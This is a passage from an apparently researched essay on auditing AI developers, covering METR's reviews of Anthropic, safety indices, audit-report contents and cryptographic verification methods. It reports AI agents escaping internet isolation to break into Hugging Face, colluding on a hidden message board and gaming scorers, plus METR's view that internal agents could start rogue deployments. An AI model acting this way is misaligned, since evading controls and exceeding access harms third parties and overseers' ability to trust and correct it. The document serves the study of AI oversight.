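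Anthropic fully resolved several objections with explanations it gave only in private. METR left these objections in the review under the label "issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that they existed and that they have to take METR's word for the answers.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had revised its report. METR's second review covers the revised version and drops two significant and six minor issues. METR published both reviews, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication. On its summary page, METR (2026) recommends the first review, which covers the report as originally submitted. A review of only the final text would not show how much the developer fixed in response to outside criticism.

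### A survey of sixteen people

The third argument was about AI systems taking over research and development (R&D) and speeding it up so much that they upset the balance of power, or escape human control. In its February report Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low". Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The catastrophe requires a model that can fully automate research in some key field.
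2. AI research is an early warning for the other fields, so a model that can't automate it isn't about to automate them.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

METR found a problem with each of the first three steps. Full automation is too high a threshold, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI carried out all the research and people only chose its direction. METR thought the early-warning claim was probably correct, but Anthropic had asserted it without an argument. An auditor can raise both objections from the published text alone.

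Most of the evidence concerned step 3, which Anthropic's own tests could no longer establish. The model scored at or near the maximum on one set of AI research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold Anthropic had set for ruling out that the model could match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model had over a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the report, none of them believed it did.

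In its March review, METR had already compared this result with the system card for the same model. There Anthropic disclosed that three of the sixteen had first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, and it followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR worried that these people might have felt pressure to change their minds. It later found no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it had received only summaries.

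For the May review, METR also received an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, and the survey questions. The questions showed that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the published result would have been the same. The introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because of its earlier randomised trials with software developers.

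Anthropic then told METR that one of the five people it had followed up with never directly answered the question. The report had counted that person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with that claim. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic's private evidence helped but was not enough by itself. Months of uneventful use are decent evidence about a model that is already released, but they don't help in deciding whether to release the next one.

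An updated version of the review drops one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in tools. The updated version keeps the objections to the survey itself.

### How much a public reader can find

A reader with only the published material could have found most of the faults METR found in Anthropic's reasoning, as well as the survey answers that changed. METR found the errors of fact (the training pressure, the missing answer, the flawed experiment) only because it could ask Anthropic questions.

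Reviewers with access to nonpublic information also dropped some of their objections. A reviewer limited to public documents will therefore miss some serious problems and raise some objections that the developer could have answered in a sentence.

*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) uses only public evidence to assess Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the model probably could not, but found that the decision depended heavily on a small number of human experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They could not tell whether this made the model look weaker than it is, and they recommended an outside assessment with access to all the non-public data.

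Many published results have this problem. For biological risk tests other than automatically graded question sets, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found too little information in developers' model cards to work out what the scores mean. By its count, the question sets made up about 80% of biological risk tests at Google DeepMind, 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic, so much of the evidence is hard for outsiders to interpret.

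Conclusions can also become outdated. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not. METR now considers periodic assessments of whole companies, such as its Frontier Risk Report, more promising than reviews of a single model at release, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

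### Scoring companies on public documents

Reviews like METR's take weeks and cover one argument by one company, while indices score many companies on the same list of questions, mostly using what the companies publish.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, according to Stanford (2025); Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

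Some of the fall in the average must come from changes to the assessment, so it doesn't show that companies had become that much more secretive. The researchers had added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public materials and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven experts then graded each company in six domains, which covered 37 indicators in total, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

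| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |

One objection to both indices is that they measure disclosure more than safety. The Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure, so a reader would be wrong to take IBM's score of 95 to mean that its models are the safest.

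The objection is stronger for the Safety Index, because information sharing has more indicators than any other domain and all three leading companies got their best grade there. But leaving that domain out only slightly lowers the simple average of the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published, from 2.55 to 2.40 for Anthropic, from 2.10 to 1.98 for OpenAI and from 1.95 to 1.80 for Google DeepMind, and the order stays the same.

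The panel also had to judge the other domains largely from documents, which is the harder problem. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will probably score badly, and one with an impressive policy that its staff ignore may score well. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that, at several companies, stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. The index includes some direct evidence, such as benchmark results, but its scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

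Indices are better at tracking promises, because promises are public documents. The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Finding this requires only comparing the old text with the new one, which an index can do for every company at once. Anthropic's survey of sixteen people is harder for an index to assess, since a grader could see that the company had run a survey and published the result, but not what the lowest answer on the form was.

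## What should a published audit report contain?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful to outsiders largely because METR disclosed what it had read, what it had asked, and which objections Anthropic answered only in private. These details let readers decide how far to rely on METR's conclusions, but many published reports omit them. There is no agreed list of what an AI audit report must contain, but the main proposals overlap a good deal.

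### The contents, and the reason for each

A usable report would cover at least the following:

1. System and version: which model the auditor assessed, with which tools, and with which safeguards on. Good behaviour with the safeguards on is weak evidence about what happens once someone gets round them.
2. Criteria: the standard the auditor applied, fixed in advance. Otherwise the auditor can choose the threshold after seeing the result.
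3. Scope and exclusions, with a reason for each exclusion. "We ran out of time" and "the developer refused" should worry a reader to different degrees.
4. Statement of conditions: the auditor's access, time and computing power, and who could edit or block the report.
5. Methods, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps.
6. Results, with counts and uncertainty. A model that "passed 99% of tests" may have passed 99 of 100 or 9,900 of 10,000. In the first case its true failure rate could be over 5%, but in the second it is very unlikely to exceed 1.3%.
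7. Limits: the assumptions behind the conclusion and the ways it could be wrong.
8. Redactions: what kind of material is missing, and whether it affects the conclusion.
9. Payment and conflicts: who chose the auditor, who paid, and what other business the two sides have.
10. The developer's reply: which errors it pointed out, which findings it disputes, and what the auditor changed as a result.
11. Expiry: the date, or the change to the system, after which the findings lapse.

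The statement of audit conditions matters most when the auditor finds no problems, because the value of that result depends almost entirely on how thoroughly the auditor was able to search for them.

### Three proposals compared

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation, interviewed ten experts, and proposed an "audit card" that describes the circumstances of an audit. The card can be a separate document or a section of a longer report. In it, the auditors explain their choices, assumptions and limitations, and cover six topics: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity includes how the developer chose the auditors, what it paid them, and what the contract forbids them to disclose. One purpose of the card is to expose "opinion shopping",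 in which a developer looks for the auditor most likely to approve.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard, written with advice from 23 experts, for developers who report how their models score on sets of chemical and biological questions. Someone grading a report can give no credit, half credit or full credit for each item in the standard. STREAM is much more specific about test methods than an audit card is. For instance, if a model graded the answers, the developer should disclose which model, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts.

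An audit report should describe exactly how a test differs from the published version it is based on. For example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI changed the questions to require open-ended answers, which made the test harder and more realistic. But a reader who doesn't know exactly what changed can't compare the score with anyone else's.

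Brundage and colleagues say a full audit report should contain the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation. Elsewhere in their proposal, they set requirements on payment, the company's responses and expiry. They also want independent watchdogs to check whether assessments meet AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that includes disclosure of access limits and publication constraints.

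| Item | Audit cards | STREAM | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version, components and tools | Exact version and active safeguards | Auditor checks that the tested system is the one in use |
| Criteria | Standards used | Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Set in advance |
| Scope and exclusions | Yes | Threat that each test addresses | Yes, with reasons |
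| Conditions | Access, time, computing power, contract terms | Time to interpret results before release | Denied access and other limits |
| Methods | Outline, with references to other guides | In detail | Enough to repeat the key steps |
| Results with uncertainty | How to interpret scores | Averages, error margins, number of runs | Conclusions with a level of assurance |
| Limits | Yes | Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | Reservations and limitations |
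| Redactions | Allowed | Outside body vouches for omitted details | Auditor confirms that the public summary is fair |
| Payment and conflicts | Yes | Not on the checklist | Yes |
| Developer's reply | Channel for corrections | Notable disagreements | Recorded, and included where appropriate |
| Expiry | Yes | Not on the checklist | Yes |

An auditor could reasonably use an audit card to report the audit's conditions and STREAM to report its results, since each makes up for the other's weaknesses. STREAM's gaps on payment and expiry make sense when a developer is describing its own tests, but would be serious in an independent audit.

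Both lists measure disclosure rather than quality. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report would get full marks for review if its authors admitted that nobody had reviewed their work and justified this. A dishonest auditor could also fill in every box. The lists mostly make omissions visible, and turn some of them into false statements that someone might later expose. They also take time to complete, which is harder on small auditors.

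### What reports contain now

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only 7 of the 20 specified the evaluators' resources, and none gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete.

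The seven reports in the sample from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes) all scored zero on integrity. The low scores therefore can't be explained only by the fact that most of the 20 were developers' own papers and model cards, and that a developer testing its own model has no outside auditor to select or pay. The only three reports that scored above zero came from developers, and the details they gave were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison.

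Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the audit process, and only 2 called for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources.

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that public reporting on third-party assessments was still inconsistent, both between developers and within the same one. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessments without naming who did them. Publishing some details could help someone build a weapon, but Brundage and colleagues think such concerns explain only part of what is missing. They rely partly on their own experience in the field, because much of this work leaves no public record.

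### Who gets which version

A report can include all eleven items and still be unfit to publish in full because its evidence contains trade secrets or security weaknesses. The usual solution is layered disclosure, which gives different readers different versions. Brundage and colleagues would add a lightly redacted version, for other employees and relevant government bodies, between the full report for the board and the summary for the public. The auditor would vouch for the fairness of the public summary, and an arbitrator would settle any disagreement between the two sides about redactions.

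McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for individual facts. A developer that leaves a dangerous detail out of its report would show that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include the body's statement about it in the report.

The public version should be written carefully because many influential readers will read nothing else. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers, who have limited time and technical knowledge, often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

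METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a working example with four competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The process then had three stages:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
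2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could redact it or have METR make it anonymous.
3. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not make such deployments highly robust against the companies' defences. These findings are unflattering to all four companies, and a company that could veto the text might have been tempted to do so.

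A company that controls the evidence still has some influence over the text, because an auditor can't publicly defend a claim whose support is secret. METR marked redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It disclosed these practices and explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

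The most troubling condition is that any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others started and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, reports produced this way will make the industry look safer than it is. At a minimum, an auditor could publish how many companies started.

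### True sentences, false impressions

A company can mislead people about an audit without saying anything false. The easiest way is to choose a narrow scope and then leave it out of the publicity. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool to 40 employers, and an auditor checks one employer's data and finds no significant gap between men and women. The vendor can then truthfully say, "An independent audit found no significant gender bias," and most customers would assume the finding applies to them.

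Selective quotation can mislead readers just as effectively. METR's May 2026 review, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the support for it inadequate. A company in that position could accurately quote the acceptance and leave out the criticism.

The best-known case is ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which HireVue publicised in 2021. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope. This was a kind of layered disclosure, but HireVue wrote the public layer itself, and people could get the audit result from its website only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. A public summary that the auditor had to approve would have been much harder to dispute.

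Goodman and Tréhu call it "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company takes credit for an audit that was too weak to justify it. They argue that a bad audit can be worse than none, because it may excuse the harm it was supposed to reveal. They propose specifying who conducts the audit, what it covers, why it is done and how, so that others can compare the results.

Weak criteria can have the same effect as narrow scope. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get outside assessments, which measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor needn't have written anything untrue, because a company can meet its own privacy goals and still break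 wiretapping law.

Even a tough, independent audit can leave a large gap. Facebook's civil rights auditors published a scathing 89-page report in 2020, but it covered only the United States, while the company's human rights record in other countries was under heavy criticism. The auditors also had no predetermined standard to apply, so neither the company nor its critics could say exactly what Facebook needed to do to pass.

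### The checklist applied to the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

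The only outside inquiry was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

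No law set the terms of this inquiry, so METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which is limited to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk and excludes what a model does during an evaluation.

| Item | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| System and version | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
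| Criteria | Seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request; no pass or fail |
| Scope and exclusions | 26 June to 13 July, dates set by OpenAI; a list of excluded topics |
| Conditions | Three researchers, six days on OpenAI's premises, no use of the main model |
| Methods | Sources of data, and heavy use of AI to analyse them |
| Results with uncertainty | Estimates, with the share of relevant activity that the data captured |
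| Limits | A long account of missing data and unreliable analysis |
| Redactions | A summary statement, and notes at particular passages |
| Payment and conflicts | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Developer's reply | Comments on drafts; a separate report that METR did not see before publication |
| Expiry | Hardly applicable to past events |

This is unusually complete compared with the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. Readers can see from it quite precisely how little the inquiry was allowed to cover. METR did not examine the similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans to fix them. The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face and how they reasoned about it, but almost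 none about whether OpenAI was careless or whether the same thing could happen again.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an inquiry should involve. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough inquiry, METR wanted to run the models involved, see either complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR eventually got most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the inquiry's scope.

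The conditions also improved during the inquiry because METR complained about them. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a decent partial check on completeness because, although both sets of records came from OpenAI, hiding an agent would have meant removing it from both.

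METR's section on limits discloses that METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. A reader could not have guessed that these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. In one case, an agent described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies from the agents but could not rule them out, and it was less confident in its findings than it would have been about a simpler incident.

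Redaction is harder to judge. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's sense of what is important. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

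After OpenAI commented on the drafts, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Correcting facts is an ordinary part of any audit, but changes of emphasis and tone are more concerning because they can alter a reader's impression without changing any facts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. This would let readers see which changes the developer requested and which ones the auditor made.

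## How can reported results be checked?

A report can disclose everything on the checklist and still contain false results. In an audit without source code, the developer usually ran the tests or controlled the machines that answered the auditor's queries. The auditor has to trust that the answers came from the right model and that nobody changed them. Researchers have found several ways a developer could abuse this trust and several ways an auditor could rely on it less. Many of their experiments use fairness audits of small models, where they can calculate exactly how much a developer gains by cheating.

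### Ways to mislead an auditor

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) introduced the term for making an unfair model look fair. In the paper, the model's owner searches for a simple list of rules that closely matches the model's decisions and also looks fair, then presents that list as the explanation of the model. Researchers now also use "fairwashing" for a system that behaves fairly only during an audit.

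The simplest trick is to change a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few. Suppose an auditor sends 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups. One altered answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a developer whose fairness gap is one point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. In general the developer must change at least

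(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, so unbalanced samples are even easier to manipulate. These changes are hard to spot, and Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who saw only the model's predictions could not detect substituted answers at all.

Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case involving Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, and had repeatedly run the same searches to delete the ads before the regulators saw them. Deleting scam ads is good, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how many scams everyone else was seeing.

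A developer can also mislead an auditor without faking answers, through its choice of model. Many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, trained over 2,000 models on each of four standard datasets and kept those whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. At least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision for 5% of people in a large income dataset, 13% and 49% in two credit datasets, and 38% in a reoffending dataset. A company in a dispute with one customer could quite possibly find a similarly accurate model that supports its side.

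Chou and colleagues call this soft manipulation, and they call editing a model's parameters directly hard manipulation. An auditor with the training code and data can detect direct edits by running the code again, which produces the unedited model. The same auditor would miss soft manipulation, because the code does produce the chosen model.

Developers can test several versions of a model and report only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. If each version independently had a 5% chance of a misleadingly good score, the chance that at least one got such a score would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

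A developer that supplies the test cases can choose ones that favor its model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how to construct a sample on which an unfair model looks fair, and examines statistical tests that compare the sample with the original data. To run such a test, an auditor needs some independent knowledge of what the data should look like.

### Re-running a sample of the tests

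The most obvious check is to repeat some of the reported tests, which auditors call re-performance. If the developer falsified b of N results and the auditor re-runs s of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is

C(N − b, s) / C(N, s)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. If a developer falsified 40 of 400 results, re-running 40 has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If it falsified only two, the chance drops to 19%, and the auditor would have to re-run 311 tests to raise it to 95%. Re-performance is therefore a good defence against wholesale invention, but a poor one against a few well-chosen changes.

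The calculation assumes that an auditor who repeats a test can recognise a false result. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the reported result is false. The auditor can ask the developer to make the model's random choices repeatable, or can compare overall rates with the reported ones, which needs a larger sample.

The developer must also hand over all its results before anyone chooses the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) demonstrates the risk with a system for spot-checking a language model's calculations, in which a formula could choose the sample from the developer's own submission. A dishonest developer could falsify a value, see which parts the formula selected, and try again until the sample missed the false values. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, an early language model. Audits can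 prevent this if the auditor or an outside source of random numbers chooses the sample after the developer has submitted its results, and if someone makes sure that each developer submits only once.

Re-running reported tests can't reveal unreported ones, so Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the developer files a plan in advance for choosing and testing the model. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting where pre-registration was required. Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as evidence for a court case, better than a product that changes every week. For products, they suggest keeping dated versions of the model, so that an auditor can check a disputed decision against the version that made it.

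### Comparing with what the public gets

An auditor can put the same question to a system twice, once through the official audit channel and once as an ordinary customer. If the answers differ, the developer may be treating the auditor specially. Godinot and colleagues call such check questions canaries. If the developer changed m of n answers, and the auditor has k canaries that each have a probability q of going unrecognised, then

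chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

With 50 canaries and q at 0.8, an auditor has an 18% chance of catching a developer that changed two answers in 400. The chance rises to 98% if the developer answers the audit with a different model whose answers differ from the public model's in 10% of cases. Canaries are therefore especially useful for detecting a swapped model, which an auditor probably could not detect from the developer's own documents.

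The second source of answers can be one that only roughly matches the official channel, a case that *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) covers. An auditor without a second source can use private knowledge of what the right answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises this approach. According to Godinot and colleagues, it works only if the developer doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. It also works less well on flexible models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large enough model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy.

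Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, but the auditor of a hiring tool or a benefits system may have no way to pose as an ordinary user. Even if the same query gets two different answers, the developer may be honest and have updated its model in between.

### Questions that the developer cannot see

Auditors often keep test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. But the questions usually stop being secret the first time anyone uses them, because an ordinary query sends them to the developer in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep a copy, but the auditor can't verify that.

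Godinot and colleagues propose a way round this for systems that give simple yes-or-no decisions. The auditor and developer agree on, say, 2,000 cases, and the developer records an answer to each. The auditor looks up 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone reads from a table. For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted entry and a 0 everywhere else. The developer's computer multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it, which removes every other entry, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. With a one-gigabyte table, each lookup takes about a tenth of a second.

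The developer now has to cheat without knowing which answers matter. To bring the gap in all 2,000 cases down by one point, it must change 10 answers, which is the same share as two in 400. But then the auditor's random 400 would still exceed the limit about half the time, so a developer who wants to be confident of passing needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues give a number of changes that is always enough:

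(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the full set, and δ is the risk of failure that the developer accepts. With a δ of 5%, the formula gives 220 changes. The formula is cautious, so a clever cheat could succeed with fewer. If the permitted gap is 10 points and about half of each group gets a "yes", the usual normal approximation gives about 84 changes. Even 84 changes would be 4% of all the answers, and would raise the chance of catching the cheat with 50 canaries from 18% to about 82%.

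Hiding the questions helped less in their calculations for three real datasets, where it often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That chance remained very low in a dataset whose smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. The auditor still needs canaries to catch a developer who answers all 2,000 questions with a fairer model than its customers get.

### Running the auditor's code on the owner's machines

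Some questions require data that a developer will never hand over, such as its users' logs. With remote execution, the auditor sends code to the data instead. In *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the non-profit OpenMined describes how this works with its free software, PySyft. The owner loads the real data onto its own server and gives the auditor a fake version with the same structure. The auditor writes code, tests it on the fake version, and submits the code to the owner. If the owner approves, the server runs the code on the real data, and the auditor receives only the answer.

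*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers examined whether its recommendation algorithm disproportionately favoured highly suggestive videos, and found that it did not. They never saw the underlying data, so both sides also avoided a long legal review. In a similar project, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI used PySyft to investigate the unpublished training data of a language model.

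Remote execution protects the owner's secrets better than it prevents the owner from cheating. Beers and Toner note that in every use so far, owners could refuse any question. The software also did not yet stop an owner from deleting records or substituting an unaudited model for the audited one. If the owner loads false data, the auditor's code will produce a false answer even when it runs correctly.

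### Secure hardware

A partial solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip maker builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The result is called an attestation. An outsider can compare the fingerprint with that of code they have inspected, and send in their data only if the two match.

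Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit that uses enclaves. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record linking the result to the fingerprints of the model and the tests. When a member of the public later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the record and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audit. Of all the methods here, this gives the most direct evidence that the audited model is the one in use, but the developer must agree to serve its customers from enclaves.

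Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Newer hardware has removed most of that cost. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% on up to eight graphics processors, although standard software settings could slow them by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and did not test whether the protection works.

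Enclaves can protect the developer's and the evaluator's secrets at once. Beers and Toner describe a 2024 trial by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had real secrets at stake. Two years later, Trask and colleagues used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the responses.

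Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose some large gaps in this protection. An enclave's guarantee depends on the software inside it, so each side was meant to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts could not send data out. Gemini depended on too much proprietary code for this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement without these checks. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator normally relies on the cloud company and the chip maker not to conspire against it. Here Google owned the model, the cloud and the attestation services, so the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in the company they were evaluating.

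The chips can fail too. Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of attack on enclaves, and anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can forge its attestations. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the audit on chips from different makers, but then a flaw in any one of them could leak the model or the questions.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

Cryptography can let people check a result by trusting mathematics instead of hardware. Kroll and colleagues suggested using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for an agency's decision rules, and the same methods can work for a model. The developer commits to its secret weights by publishing a short string computed from them. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they gave a certain result on a test.

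Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed such a protocol for language models. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model predicts text equally well in two dialects:

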